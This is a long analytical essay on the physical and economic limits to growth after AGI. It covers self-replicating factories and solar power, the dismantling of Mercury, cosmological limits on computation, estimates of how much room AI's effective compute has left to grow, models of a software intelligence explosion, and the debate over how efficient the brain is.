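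The value that US manufacturing adds each year is about half the value of its buildings and machines, which suggests that factories devoted to copying themselves would double in about two years. Forethought thinks better management by AI could cut this to about one year. Robots would also become cheaper to make with experience, and Forethought estimates that their number would have to double between one and five times for the growth rate to double. Growth would then be hyperbolic, with an exponent φ between 1.2 and 2. If it takes three doublings to double the growth rate, and the first doubling takes a year, infinitely many doublings would fit into just under five years, so something else would have to limit the pace.

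Forethought uses biology to estimate the shortest plausible doubling time for robots. Rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, so it puts the limit at days or weeks. One reader objected that evolution need not have produced the fastest possible replicator, just as a cheetah's speed doesn't limit how fast a machine can go. This is a fair objection, since the animal examples show that such doubling times are possible without ruling out shorter ones.

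Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, also uses data on US industry to estimate a doubling time of about a year. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do the cognitive work humans do. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, Binder asks how much faster growth could be with a power supply designed to reproduce quickly. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, it takes ten days to generate the energy used to make it. Even if all the panels' output went into making more panels, their number could grow by at most 10 per cent a day.

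By Binder's figures, present-day solar power takes about 1.6 years to generate the energy used to build it, partly because manufacturers build panels to last for decades. His design lasts one year. It is a plastic film, more like the sheeting farmers lay over soil than an ordinary panel, with two light-absorbing layers each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Robots would unroll it and staple it to the ground. The whole system, including iron-air batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre power line, would take about ten days to generate the energy used to build it.

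The factories also take energy to build. This hardly matters in a slow-growing economy, where that energy is spread over decades of output. It matters more when capacity doubles every few weeks, because most factories are new and have produced little. Including the energy and time needed to build the factories, Binder calculates a minimum doubling time of 16 days for this design. Across his four designs, the minimum is between about ten days and a month, even with long transport delays.

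Panels covering all the Earth's land would supply about 6,000 trillion watts, 300 times present energy use. Reaching that from today's level would take only about eight doublings, or a little over four months at 16 days each. Materials would probably run short first. The design would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 trillion watts, although seawater contains more iodine and other designs might avoid caesium. On Binder's figures, the panels would need more than all known copper resources before they covered a third of the land, although he expects copper to run short only when they cover most of it.

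Binder's result is a limit on how fast energy production could grow. He thinks robots and computer chips may be harder to multiply because their supply chains are longer. A reader who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder by Moorhouse (2026), thought Binder's work showed that an industrial explosion was possible but revealed little about how likely it was. Present robot production is much slower. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* reports that factories made about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025, and that annual production is doubling only every eight years. Production of humanoid robots is doubling every six months, but from a base of just 16,000.

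Space industry could also start small. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) estimates that 12 tonnes of equipment, landed on the Moon over about 20 years, would be enough to start an industry that could sustain and expand itself. People would control the machines remotely at first, but the machines would be fully autonomous before they spread to the asteroid belt.

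### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated how quickly robots could build a Dyson swarm out of Mercury. They start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. They assume that a third of the sunlight becomes usable power and that a tenth of that power goes into launching material into space. They also assume that half of the material is suitable for collectors, and that each batch takes five years to process and put into orbit.

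At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a square metre receives about 9,000 watts, of which 300 would go into lifting. That would lift about a tonne of material a year, and half a tonne makes 135 square metres of new collector. Even with the five-year delay, the collecting area would double about every eight and a half months on average. Armstrong and Sandberg found that Mercury would be gone in 31 years, and that most of it would leave in the last four. If each collector lifted a tenth as much, the swarm would take only about 60 per cent longer.

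Waste heat is a more serious problem. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the difficulty of cooling Mercury's core, but their schedule doesn't allow for it. Nine-tenths of the power is lost or goes into processing rock, and most of that becomes heat. The other tenth supplies the 1.8 × 10<sup>30</sup> joules needed to pull Mercury apart against its own gravity, so the heat would come to about nine times that. Over four years, this is more than a billion watts for every square metre of the planet's surface. To radiate it away, the surface would have to reach about 13,000 kelvin, more than twice the temperature of the Sun's surface.

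Dismantling Mercury would take about 120,000 years if the planet stayed at 1,000 kelvin and shed heat only from its own surface. Huge radiators, processing in orbit and more efficient machines could all shorten this, but 31 years looks far too optimistic.

### Beyond the Sun

A civilisation that had captured all the Sun's light would need other stars to keep growing. Suppose it uses all the starlight within a distance *X*. Its energy supply is proportional to *X*³, so for the supply to grow at a rate *r*, *X* has to grow at *r*/3. The frontier then moves outwards at *rX*/3, which reaches the speed of light *c* when

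*X* = 3*c*/*r*

Nachtrieb and Smith call this the Asimov Limit, after the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov. A civilisation growing at 1 per cent a year reaches it at 300 light-years, and one growing at 15 per cent reaches it at 20 light-years. The region within 20 light-years has about 130 times the Sun's output, enough for only 33 more years of growth at that rate. Beyond the limit, the supply can grow no faster than the cube of time.

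Even cubic growth cannot continue for ever, because the space between distant galaxies is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. A spacecraft can therefore never reach a galaxy beyond a certain distance. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that probes launched now could reach about 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light, 762 million at 80 per cent and 4.1 billion at 99 per cent. The observable universe contains about 170 billion bright galaxies, so about 98 per cent are out of reach even for the fastest of these probes.

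The title *Eternity in six hours* refers to the energy needed to launch the probes. In one version, the civilisation sends two fusion-powered probes to each of the 762 million galaxies at 80 per cent of light speed. Each probe weighs 15 tonnes, nearly all of it fuel for slowing down, and carries a 30-gram machine that can build copies of itself on arrival. Launching them all takes 1.37 × 10<sup>30</sup> joules, or six hours of the Sun's output once losses are counted. The energy needed depends heavily on the machine's mass. With a 500-tonne machine, the paper's upper estimate, the launch would take 11,400 years of the Sun's output.

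### A bound on all future computing

In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), the physicists Krauss and Starkman estimated how much information anyone could ever process in an expanding universe. They imagined a civilisation that sends out machines at nearly the speed of light to turn matter into radiation and beam it home. Accelerating expansion creates a *horizon*, a distance beyond which nothing sent from now on can ever reach us. Only matter within half that distance is useful, because the machines have to travel out and their radiation has to come back.

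A sphere of half the radius has an eighth of the volume. Expansion also stretches the radiation on its way back, which reduces its energy to an eighth on average. The civilisation therefore collects at most 1/64 of the energy of the matter inside the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10<sup>67</sup> joules.

The horizon also gives off faint radiation at a temperature of roughly 3 × 10<sup>−30</sup> kelvin, and keeping a computer colder than this would take constant work. Krauss and Starkman divided the total energy by the Landauer limit at that temperature, which gave 1.35 × 10<sup>120</sup> bits.

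They concluded that Moore's law could not continue for more than 600 years. They don't show the calculation, but 1.35 × 10<sup>120</sup> is about 2<sup>399</sup>, and 400 doublings at 18 months each take 600 years. This count starts from a single bit. A computer that performs 10<sup>10</sup> operations a second, as Lloyd assumed, already does about 2<sup>58</sup> in a year. If each operation processes one bit, only about 340 doublings remain, which would take 510 years.

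Moore's law would have to end much sooner than this, because the bound includes energy from galaxies billions of light-years away. In 510 years, a civilisation could collect energy only from within 255 light-years, because its machines would have to travel out and send the energy back.

The bound also applies only to computing that erases bits, and a reversible computer could perform more steps on the same energy. Krauss and Starkman also considered leaving the computers where the matter is and sending only the results home. They limited the computing by operations per unit of energy and by the time before each computer lost contact with home, and the total was about a sixth of the main bound. Both figures assume that the energy driving the expansion stays constant. If that energy grew stronger, the limits would be much tighter.

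### Waiting for a colder universe

The energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, so the same energy can erase more bits in a colder universe. The cosmic background radiation, left over from the early universe, is now at about 3 kelvin and cools as space expands. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) calculates that the radiation will become colder than the cosmological horizon in about 1.4 trillion years. A joule could then erase about 10<sup>30</sup> times as many bits as it can today.

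According to the aestivation hypothesis, we may see no aliens because advanced civilisations spread early, secured enough matter and energy, and then went to sleep until the universe is colder, when erasing a bit will take less energy. The name comes from the zoological term for sleeping through a hot season. Reversible computing would not remove the reason to wait, because a computer still has to erase bits to correct errors and clear new memory.

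Sleepers might not wait the full 1.4 trillion years. After about 270 billion years, when the temperature reaches 10<sup>−8</sup> kelvin, further cooling would stop reducing errors because particles would cross the barriers between memory states by quantum tunnelling. At any temperature above absolute zero, each erasure takes some energy, so a civilisation with finite resources can perform only a finite number of erasures.

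Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that there is no reason to wait yet. They point out that a computer erasing bits uses up *negentropy*, the difference between a system's maximum entropy and its actual entropy. Erasing one bit of data takes one bit of negentropy at any temperature.

An engine running between a hot object and a cold one can power the erasures and put the unwanted entropy into the cold object, until both reach the same temperature. The background radiation plays no part in this, so waiting for it to cool gains nothing. The present universe is full of stars, planets and gas that could take the entropy, which Sandberg and colleagues had assumed must go into the background radiation.

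Waiting would pay only after a civilisation had brought all its matter to one temperature. Its sole remaining source of negentropy would be the difference between that matter and the colder sky. If the matter is at temperature *T<sub>R</sub>* and the sky at *T*, and the matter's heat capacity is *C*, the number of bits it can erase is

*C*/(*k* ln 2) × (*T<sub>R</sub>*/*T* − 1 − ln(*T<sub>R</sub>*/*T*))

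With matter at 300 kelvin and the sky at 3 kelvin, the second bracket is about 94. With the sky at 0.3 kelvin it is about 992, so waiting for the sky to cool allows more than ten times as many erasures. A civilisation that used each small drop in temperature as it happened would gain almost nothing from the cooling.

Bennett and colleagues think that a civilisation could put off even this reason to wait. It could build insulated containers to trap some of the background radiation, let its other matter cool into them, and repeat this until it had used all the matter within reach. They also doubt that waiting would still have an advantage in a more realistic model of the expanding universe.

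Their reply seems right about when to compute, but both papers imply that a civilisation trying to maximise its computing should not let resources go to waste in the meantime. Stars waste enormous amounts of energy by radiating light into empty space. Sandberg and colleagues therefore predicted that astronomers should find such processes strongly suppressed wherever a civilisation was waiting.

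## How far is today's technology from the physical limits?

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a rough research note from the group Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimated that the *effective compute* available to AI could grow by 24 to 33 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. Effective compute is the amount of computation adjusted for how efficiently software uses it. Doubling the number of chips doubles effective compute, and so does software that does the same job in half as many operations. Gains from different sources multiply, so their orders of magnitude add up. They attributed about 13 to better software, 6 to better chips and 5 to making more chips on Earth. Capturing all the Sun's energy would add another 9.

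### Software

The software figure starts from how much computing a person needs in order to learn. If a brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, 30 years of life come to about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Davidson and colleagues compared this with the computing that OpenAI's GPT-6, which did not yet exist, would use to learn from its training data. They assumed that the jump in computing from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which gave 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP. If each of those operations were as useful as one in a brain, people would learn 100,000 times more efficiently than GPT-6, so software would have room to improve by at least five orders of magnitude.

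The brain is unlikely to be the best possible learner, so Davidson and colleagues added another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for better data and learning methods. This brought the total to between 9 and 17, and they took the midpoint, 13. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published a month later, gives 12 in its body but 13 in its summary. It estimates that software has room for about four more jumps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, better chips for two, and more chips for between two and five.

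### What GPT-6 took to train

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company trained it on more than 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, in its largest run so far. The chips were Nvidia Grace Blackwells, according to a post by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, quoted in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) says the run lasted 90 to 120 days but doesn't explain where the figure comes from.

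Each of these GPUs contains two processor dies, and each die can do 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second on 4-bit numbers, according to Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026). 100,000 GPUs running at full speed for 120 days would do about 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, a tenth of what Davidson and colleagues assumed. The real total is probably lower, because training usually needs 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, which cut the speed to a half or a quarter, and large clusters tend to reach about 40 per cent of their top speed. Adjusting for both gives a rough estimate of 1 to 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

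Other evidence fits this. Nesov's own estimate for the largest training runs of 2026 is 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup>, and he doesn't expect runs to pass 10<sup>29</sup> until about 2031. Epoch AI gives 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> for the 2025 model Grok 4, whose training run was the largest it knew of at the time, and finds that frontier training runs grow about fivefold a year. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how AI companies now put a lot of their computing into experiments that test training methods, which may be one reason for the shortfall. Huang expects 400,000 GPUs to come online next. Even a run of the same length on all of them, with the same chips, would use less than a tenth of 10<sup>29</sup>.

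If GPT-6 took about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, its training was only three orders of magnitude less efficient than a human life, and the software figure falls from 13 to about 11. Like the original calculation, this assumes that GPT-6 gets as much out of each operation as a brain does, which was a convenient guess in early 2025 and is easier to defend now. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says he personally believes the company has reached artificial general intelligence, though he leaves it to users to decide whether Astra counts.

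However, one person may be the wrong comparison for GPT-6, which has learned material from far more fields than anyone could study. A thousand specialists would together need 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP to learn what they know. On that comparison the gap disappears, and software can improve further only by becoming more efficient than the human brain, a range where the estimates are weakest.

### Chips

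The chip figure comes from the Landauer limit, which allows about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> bit erasures per joule at room temperature. To convert erasures into FLOP, Davidson and colleagues considered arithmetic on 8-bit numbers. An operation takes two numbers (16 bits) and outputs one (8 bits), so it erases at least 8 bits. They rounded this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a limit of 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per joule. They estimated that the best chips of the time achieved 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per joule, which leaves room for improvement by a factor of three million, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude.

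Their figure for existing chips was slightly higher than chips achieved at the time. A rack of 72 Grace Blackwell GPUs draws about 140 kilowatts and, on Nesov's figures, can do 7.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second with 4-bit numbers, or 5 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per joule. A rack of Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, draws 225 kilowatts but does 3.5 times as many operations per second, or 1.1 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per joule. Using 4-bit numbers also raises the limit, to about 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per joule, because each operation loses only about half as many bits. Current chips are therefore about seven orders of magnitude from the limit.

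The racks that trained GPT-6 would have used roughly 500 gigawatt-hours of electricity, not counting cooling. At 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per joule, the same training would take about 14 kilowatt-hours, enough to drive an electric car about 80 kilometres.

Conventional chips probably can't get that far. A standard circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers has a few hundred logic gates, and most of them erase something, so ten erasures per operation is possible only if nearly all the intermediate steps are reversible. With 300 erasures, the limit drops by about one and a half orders of magnitude. Reliability also takes extra energy. If logic circuits need as much as Shimizu and colleagues' memory cell, about 45 times the Landauer limit, the limit drops by about another one and a half orders. This leaves about four orders of magnitude of improvement for chips that compute much as today's do.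 For chips made much as they are now, Davidson and colleagues cite an Epoch estimate of only about 200-fold. Fully reversible computers could go beyond all of these figures.

### Making more chips

Running more chips takes more energy. Davidson and colleagues estimated that AI chips used between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity, and thought this share could grow a hundredfold. They also thought solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Together, these increases would give AI chips about 300,000 times as much energy, a gain of a little over five orders of magnitude. Collecting the Sun's whole output would multiply the energy by another billion.

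The share of electricity is already out of date. Nesov expects OpenAI and Anthropic to have 3 to 4 gigawatts of computing each by the end of 2026. Together, the two companies alone would use about 0.2 per cent of the world's electricity, so AI's share has less than a hundredfold left to grow. The factor of 3,000 also looks high, since Binder's figures imply that solar panels on all the Earth's land would supply only about 300 times present energy use. Four orders of magnitude is a safer estimate for the Earth. The total for the Sun hardly changes, because its output doesn't depend on how much of the Earth has panels.

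With these inputs, software has about 11 orders of magnitude of room for improvement, ideal irreversible chips about 7, and chip production 4 on Earth or 14 with the Sun. The total is 22 to 32 orders of magnitude, close to the original totals, although some of the separate figures rose and others fell. Forethought estimates that effective compute for training has recently doubled about every three months. At that rate, 22 orders of magnitude would take 18 years and 32 would take 27, far less than the 250 years Lloyd expected Moore's law to take to reach the ultimate laptop. It is hard to imagine building a Dyson swarm that quickly, but the software and chip limits could matter within the lifetime of most people now alive.

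### How the distance shapes an intelligence explosion

AI software could improve quickly without new chips if AI systems took over the work of improving it. Davidson and Houlden (2025) modelled this scenario in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Their model begins when an AI company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. From then on, the company's supply of chips stays fixed and only the software improves.

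Each doubling of software takes a certain time, and the next one takes that time multiplied by

2<sup>*p*(1/*r* − 1)</sup>

Here *r* is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last. *p* accounts for twice as many researchers working side by side not making progress twice as fast. Davidson and Houlden's median values are 1.2 for *r* and 0.3 for *p*, so each doubling takes about 3 per cent less time than the one before. They assume that software has recently doubled every three months and that automating research speeds this up by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. At the median speed-up, the first doubling would take about 11 days.

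In the model, software can improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude from its starting level before it reaches a ceiling. This range assumes that training AI able to automate research takes 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, a tenth of what the earlier note assumed for GPT-6. Each doubling lowers *r* by the same amount, so that *r* reaches zero at the ceiling. If *r* starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude away, *r* falls below 1 after a sixth of the distance. Progress therefore speeds up for less than two orders of magnitude, then slows down for the remaining nine or so.

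Here the ceiling slows progress from the first doubling, and moving it further away makes the explosion both longer and faster. In the hyperbolic equation with a limit, by contrast, the ceiling has almost no effect until the last moment. The difference comes entirely from the rule for how *r* declines. Davidson and Houlden say this rule could easily be wrong in either direction, since returns might collapse while software is still far below the ceiling, or hold up until software is within one order of magnitude of it.

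The model was run many times, with each input drawn at random from its range. A "year of progress" here means a tenfold increase in effective compute, roughly the yearly gain from chips and software combined in recent years.

| Progress from software alone | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

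In a version where automation arrives gradually over five years, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to about 30 per cent. That version starts from less advanced software, which is further from the ceiling and has a higher *r*.

Davidson and Houlden also conclude that progress won't be 30 times faster over a whole year without a radically new approach to AI. This follows from their assumption that the ceiling is at most 16 orders of magnitude away, since 30 years of progress would need 30. The ten-year result also depends partly on their assumptions. They treat every distance between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude as equally likely, so in 40 per cent of their runs the ceiling is too close to allow ten years of progress at any speed.

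The assumed distance to the ceiling also affects the model through *r*. From their evidence, they first estimated *r* at about 1.7, then lowered it to 1.2 because software will have moved closer to its ceiling by the time AI automates research. They calculated this correction by assuming that the ceiling is about ten orders of magnitude away. Assuming a more distant ceiling would have led to a smaller correction and a faster predicted explosion.

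### Seven guesses about the brain

Most of the uncertainty about the ceiling concerns how far learning could improve beyond the human brain. Davidson and Houlden estimated this by listing possible gains and guessing the size of each.

| Possible gain over human learning | Estimated size |
|---|---|
| More data for a network of the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Learning only relevant material, all day | 3 to 10 times |
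| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| A fundamentally better learning method | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between minds | 3 to 10 times |

The first row has the most evidence behind it. The brain has about 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, the connections between nerve cells, which resemble the adjustable numbers, or parameters, in an AI model. If a person takes in one piece of data per second, they get only 10<sup>9</sup> in 30 years. A well-known rule of thumb for language models is to train on about 20 pieces of data per parameter, which is two million times more than the brain gets. Nobody knows whether this rule applies to brains, but if it does, a smaller network trained for longer could use 30,000 times less computing to match a brain.

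The physical constraints in the fourth row are also specific. Signals travel slowly through the brain, and a synapse can adjust only to what happens near it, while a computer can update a whole network at once. The estimates in the later rows have much less support. Multiplying all the estimates gives between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude, but Davidson and Houlden cut the upper figure to 10 because some of the gains might overlap.

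One reader objected that nothing in the paper justifies these ranges. If a fundamentally better learning method might be 30 times more efficient, the reader asked, why not 3,000 or three million times? The Landauer limit sets a minimum on the energy a computation takes, but it barely constrains how many computations it takes to learn something. The reader worried that a formal model and thousands of simulated runs would make the forecast look better supported than it was.

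Davidson conceded much of this. The figures were guesses from people with relevant expertise, and the one for better learning methods was especially poorly grounded. Davidson agreed that a wider range would be reasonable but thought the list was still somewhat informative. Ten orders of magnitude is a lot by historical standards. The largest well-measured gain in training efficiency, for reaching the level of GPT-2, was about two orders of magnitude in three years. Another reader pointed out that the cost of transistors fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson replied that transistors started out far worse than anything evolution had produced, whereas these gains would have to be improvements on the brain.

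Davidson then reran the model with the upper limit on gains beyond the brain raised from 10 orders of magnitude to 16. The chance of three years' progress in one year barely changed, but the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points, so only the ten-year estimate depends much on guesses about the limit.

The objection seems right about the software limit itself. Physicists can measure the Sun's output and calculate the minimum heat released by erasing a bit, but no comparable theory sets the minimum computation a mind needs. The 11 or 13 orders of magnitude for software come from a survey of opinion, and they make up about half of the total on Earth.

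### Is the brain already near the limit?

The brain is also a benchmark for hardware. Yudkowsky argues that it is very inefficient, because nerve cells have to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of fibre before they can fire again. He estimates that it computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows at its temperature. The engineer Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, disagrees that the brain is so inefficient, and so thinks it will be much harder for machines to far surpass people.

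The disagreement is partly about what counts as efficient. Cannell accepts that the brain uses far more energy than an ideal reversible computer would, but argues that the brain is close to the *Pareto frontier*, the set of designs that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. A car can be well designed even though it travels far below the speed of light. Reversible computers would save energy by being larger, slower or more sensitive to noise, so their lower energy use isn't evidence that the brain is wasteful.

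Cannell estimates that the brain performs about 10<sup>14</sup> synaptic operations per second on 10 watts, or 10<sup>−13</sup> joules per operation. A millionfold improvement would reduce this to 10<sup>−19</sup> joules, about 35 times the Landauer limit for a single bit at body temperature. He considers this too little for a reliable operation that erases information, given how much a synapse does. The memory-cell figure supports him, since it is above 10<sup>−19</sup> joules for a single bit.

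But a thousandfold improvement could still be possible even if a millionfold one is not. Suppose a synaptic operation erases ten bits, each at 45 times the Landauer limit. It would need about 1.3 × 10<sup>−18</sup> joules, roughly 75,000 times less than the brain uses. The brain is near the physical limit only if other energy requirements account for most of that gap. Carrying signals is the obvious candidate, since wires already account for most of the delay in computer chips. But these other requirements depend on materials and layout, so they are much less certain than the Landauer limit.

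Yudkowsky's other argument is about speed. A nerve cell can perform perhaps a hundred steps in a row each second, while a chip can perform billions. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one by doing its jobs one at a time, but a slow parallel machine can't do a long chain of steps quickly. He concludes that a good designer could build general intelligence with fewer total operations than the brain needs. Cannell replies that a chip working on one instruction at a time would waste nearly all of its 100 billion transistors, and that the AI systems that succeeded are highly parallel and loosely modelled on the brain. His reply is good evidence about the most efficient way to build AI at present, but it doesn't answer the point that a machine that can work both serially and in parallel has options that evolution never had.

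They disagree about software for similar reasons. Cannell argues that evolution searched for good neural circuits for hundreds of millions of years and that researchers have since rediscovered the same solutions, so a method many orders of magnitude better probably doesn't exist. He adds that AlphaZero, the program that taught itself to play Go better than any human, needed far more games than a human expert plays in a lifetime. Davidson and Houlden answer this kind of argument by pointing to the constraints on evolution in their list. Evolution had to describe the brain in a genome of about a billion bits and build it out of slow cells, and it searched blindly.

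Progress in chips will soon test part of this. If a brain does 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second on 20 watts, it gets 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per joule, about five times as much as a Rubin rack. Cannell thinks imitating the brain on a GPU would take perhaps 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second. With his figure of 10 watts for the brain, that makes it about 90 times as efficient as the rack. The 200-fold improvement that Epoch expects from present methods would take chips past both figures. If chips then kept improving at the same size and speed, the brain could not have been close to the frontier.

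Even if Cannell is right about energy, machines could still far surpass people, because a data centre can use much more power than the roughly 20 watts a brain runs on. Infobae estimates that a cluster of 400,000 GPUs would need 1.2 gigawatts, enough to power 60 million brains. If machines never became more efficient than the brain, they could still advance by being built in greater numbers. Progress would be slower, though, because power stations take longer to build than software takes to copy.

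### Motors, heat pumps and rocks

Most other technologies have much less room to improve. The philosopher Magnus Vinding lists several that cannot become many times more efficient. A machine that already turns 95 per cent of its energy into useful work, for example, can become only about a twentieth more efficient. But figures attributed to Sandberg suggest that larger gains are possible in heat pumps, farming and rock crushing.

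| Technology | Typical or best today | Physical limit | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large electric motor | 95% | 100% | 1.05 times |
| Best laboratory solar cell | 47.6% | about 87% | 1.8 times |
| Heat pump, from 0 °C to 20 °C | 3 to 4 units of heat per unit of work | 14.7 | about 4 times |
| Crops turning sunlight into plant matter | about 1% | about 5% | about 5 times |
| Grinding rock | about 1% | 100% | about 100 times |
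| AI chips | 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per joule | 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> | about 3 million times |

The second law of thermodynamics sets the heat pump's limit, which is the indoor temperature in kelvin divided by the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures, here 293 divided by 20. Grinding has so much room for improvement because most of the energy in a mill goes into heat, noise and wear, and very little into breaking the rock's bonds.

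Both sides are therefore partly right. Some physical technologies could improve a hundredfold and others hardly at all, but computing has more than 10,000 times as much room to improve as any physical technology in the table. Growth in most physical industries will have to come mainly from using more energy and materials, unless people find ways to meet the same needs without the same devices. For example, a well-insulated house needs hardly any heating, so people can keep warm using less energy even if heat pumps stop improving. Likewise, food made in a factory with solar electricity would not be limited by the efficiency of photosynthesis. These substitutions could save much more than better machines, and they make it harder to say where the limit for a whole industry is.

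### Would the limits block explosive growth this century?

In 2023 Epoch AI reviewed the arguments about whether AI could cause explosive economic growth, meaning growth of about 30 per cent a year, roughly ten times the recent rate. It judged physical limits very unlikely to prevent such growth before 2100.

Later work supports that judgement about whether such growth could begin. If energy use rose as fast as output, with no gain in efficiency, growth of 30 per cent a year would produce enough waste heat to warm the Earth by 1 °C in about 17 years and by 10 °C in about 26. By then the economy would be some 900 times larger. Binder's solar designs, which could in principle double in weeks, suggest that energy production could keep up for at least the first part of this growth.

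But growth that begins this century need not last until 2100. At 30 per cent a year from now until then, output would grow about 270-million-fold. If energy use grew at the same rate, after about 35 years it would exceed all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and most industry would have to move into space.

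## Could progress stop long before it reaches the physical limits?

Physical limits seem to allow AI another 22 to 32 orders of magnitude of improvement. But progress could stagnate before most of that is achieved if good ideas run out, or if researchers can't test and build them.

### Easy improvements come first

Hanson argued in his 1998 symposium that a sensible engineer makes the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work. He thought that some people pictured a lone engineer repeatedly redesigning itself to be 1 per cent smarter, and assumed that the task never got harder. On that assumption, if the first redesign takes a month, each later one takes about 1 per cent less time than the one before, and infinitely many redesigns fit into 101 months.

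The outcome depends on how much more work each redesign takes than the last. If it takes half a per cent more, the engineer still finishes each one faster than the one before, and would complete infinitely many in 202 months. If it takes 2 per cent more, each redesign takes longer than the last, even though the engineer keeps getting cleverer.

Hanson thought that, in practice, problems had become harder as fast as the ability to solve them had grown. IQ scores had risen for a century without accelerating. Computers had made engineers more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because chips had become harder to design.

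In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured how much harder technological progress had become. They found, as Thorstad reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, halving about every ten years. Chips kept improving at the same pace only because the industry put 18 times as much effort into research. Thorstad gives similar figures for other fields. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, and in the 2000s to fewer than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

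Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish are caught first, and the rest are harder to catch. Research also gets harder because people have to learn more before they can contribute anything new. Artificial researchers might cope better with that problem, but they too would be left with the harder discoveries.

### When automated research outruns the difficulty

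The best reply is that the number of artificial researchers could grow along with the technology. Let *I* stand for the capability of AI systems, and suppose that the amount of research they do is proportional to *I*. Suppose also that the work needed for the next doubling of *I* grows as *I*<sup>β</sup>. That doubling then takes a time proportional to

*I*<sup>β</sup>/*I* = *I*<sup>β−1</sup>

If β is below 1, each doubling of capability increases the work needed for the next but less than doubles it, so automated research achieves each doubling sooner than the last.

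Chips meet this condition easily. In the 43 years that Bloom and colleagues studied, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 or 22 times, while the research effort per doubling rose 18-fold, or by a little over four doublings. This makes β about 0.19, so each doubling took about 14 per cent more research effort than the one before. If the supply of chip researchers had doubled every time the number of transistors did, Moore's law would have accelerated sharply.

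Farming fails the same test. The effort needed for a given rate of growth in yields rose about 1.9-fold in 20 years, so β would be below 1 only if yields had risen more than 1.9-fold in that time, and they did not. AI software narrowly passes on Davidson and Houlden's median estimate, which corresponds to a β of about 0.83.

Without automation, rising difficulty could slow progress drastically. Today's AI chips are about seven orders of magnitude less efficient than the Landauer limit allows. If efficiency doubled every two years, closing that gap would take about 46 years. If the number of researchers stayed fixed, and the next doubling took two years but each later one took 14 per cent longer than the one before, it would take about 300 years.

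Thorstad also criticises a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which the growth rate of machine intelligence equals the design effort put into it divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Bostrom got hyperbolic growth by assuming that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence. He justified this with Moore's law, assuming that roughly constant effort had kept it going. Thorstad correctly objects that the effort was far from constant.

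However, correcting the error does not change the result much. Chip capacity rose about three-million-fold over those 43 years and research effort rose 18-fold, so the effort per unit of capacity still fell by a factor of about 165,000. Putting this into Bostrom's formula lowers the growth exponent φ from 2 to about 1.8. From the same starting growth rate, capability would still become infinite in the equation, but reaching that point would take about 25% longer.

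### What more computing buys

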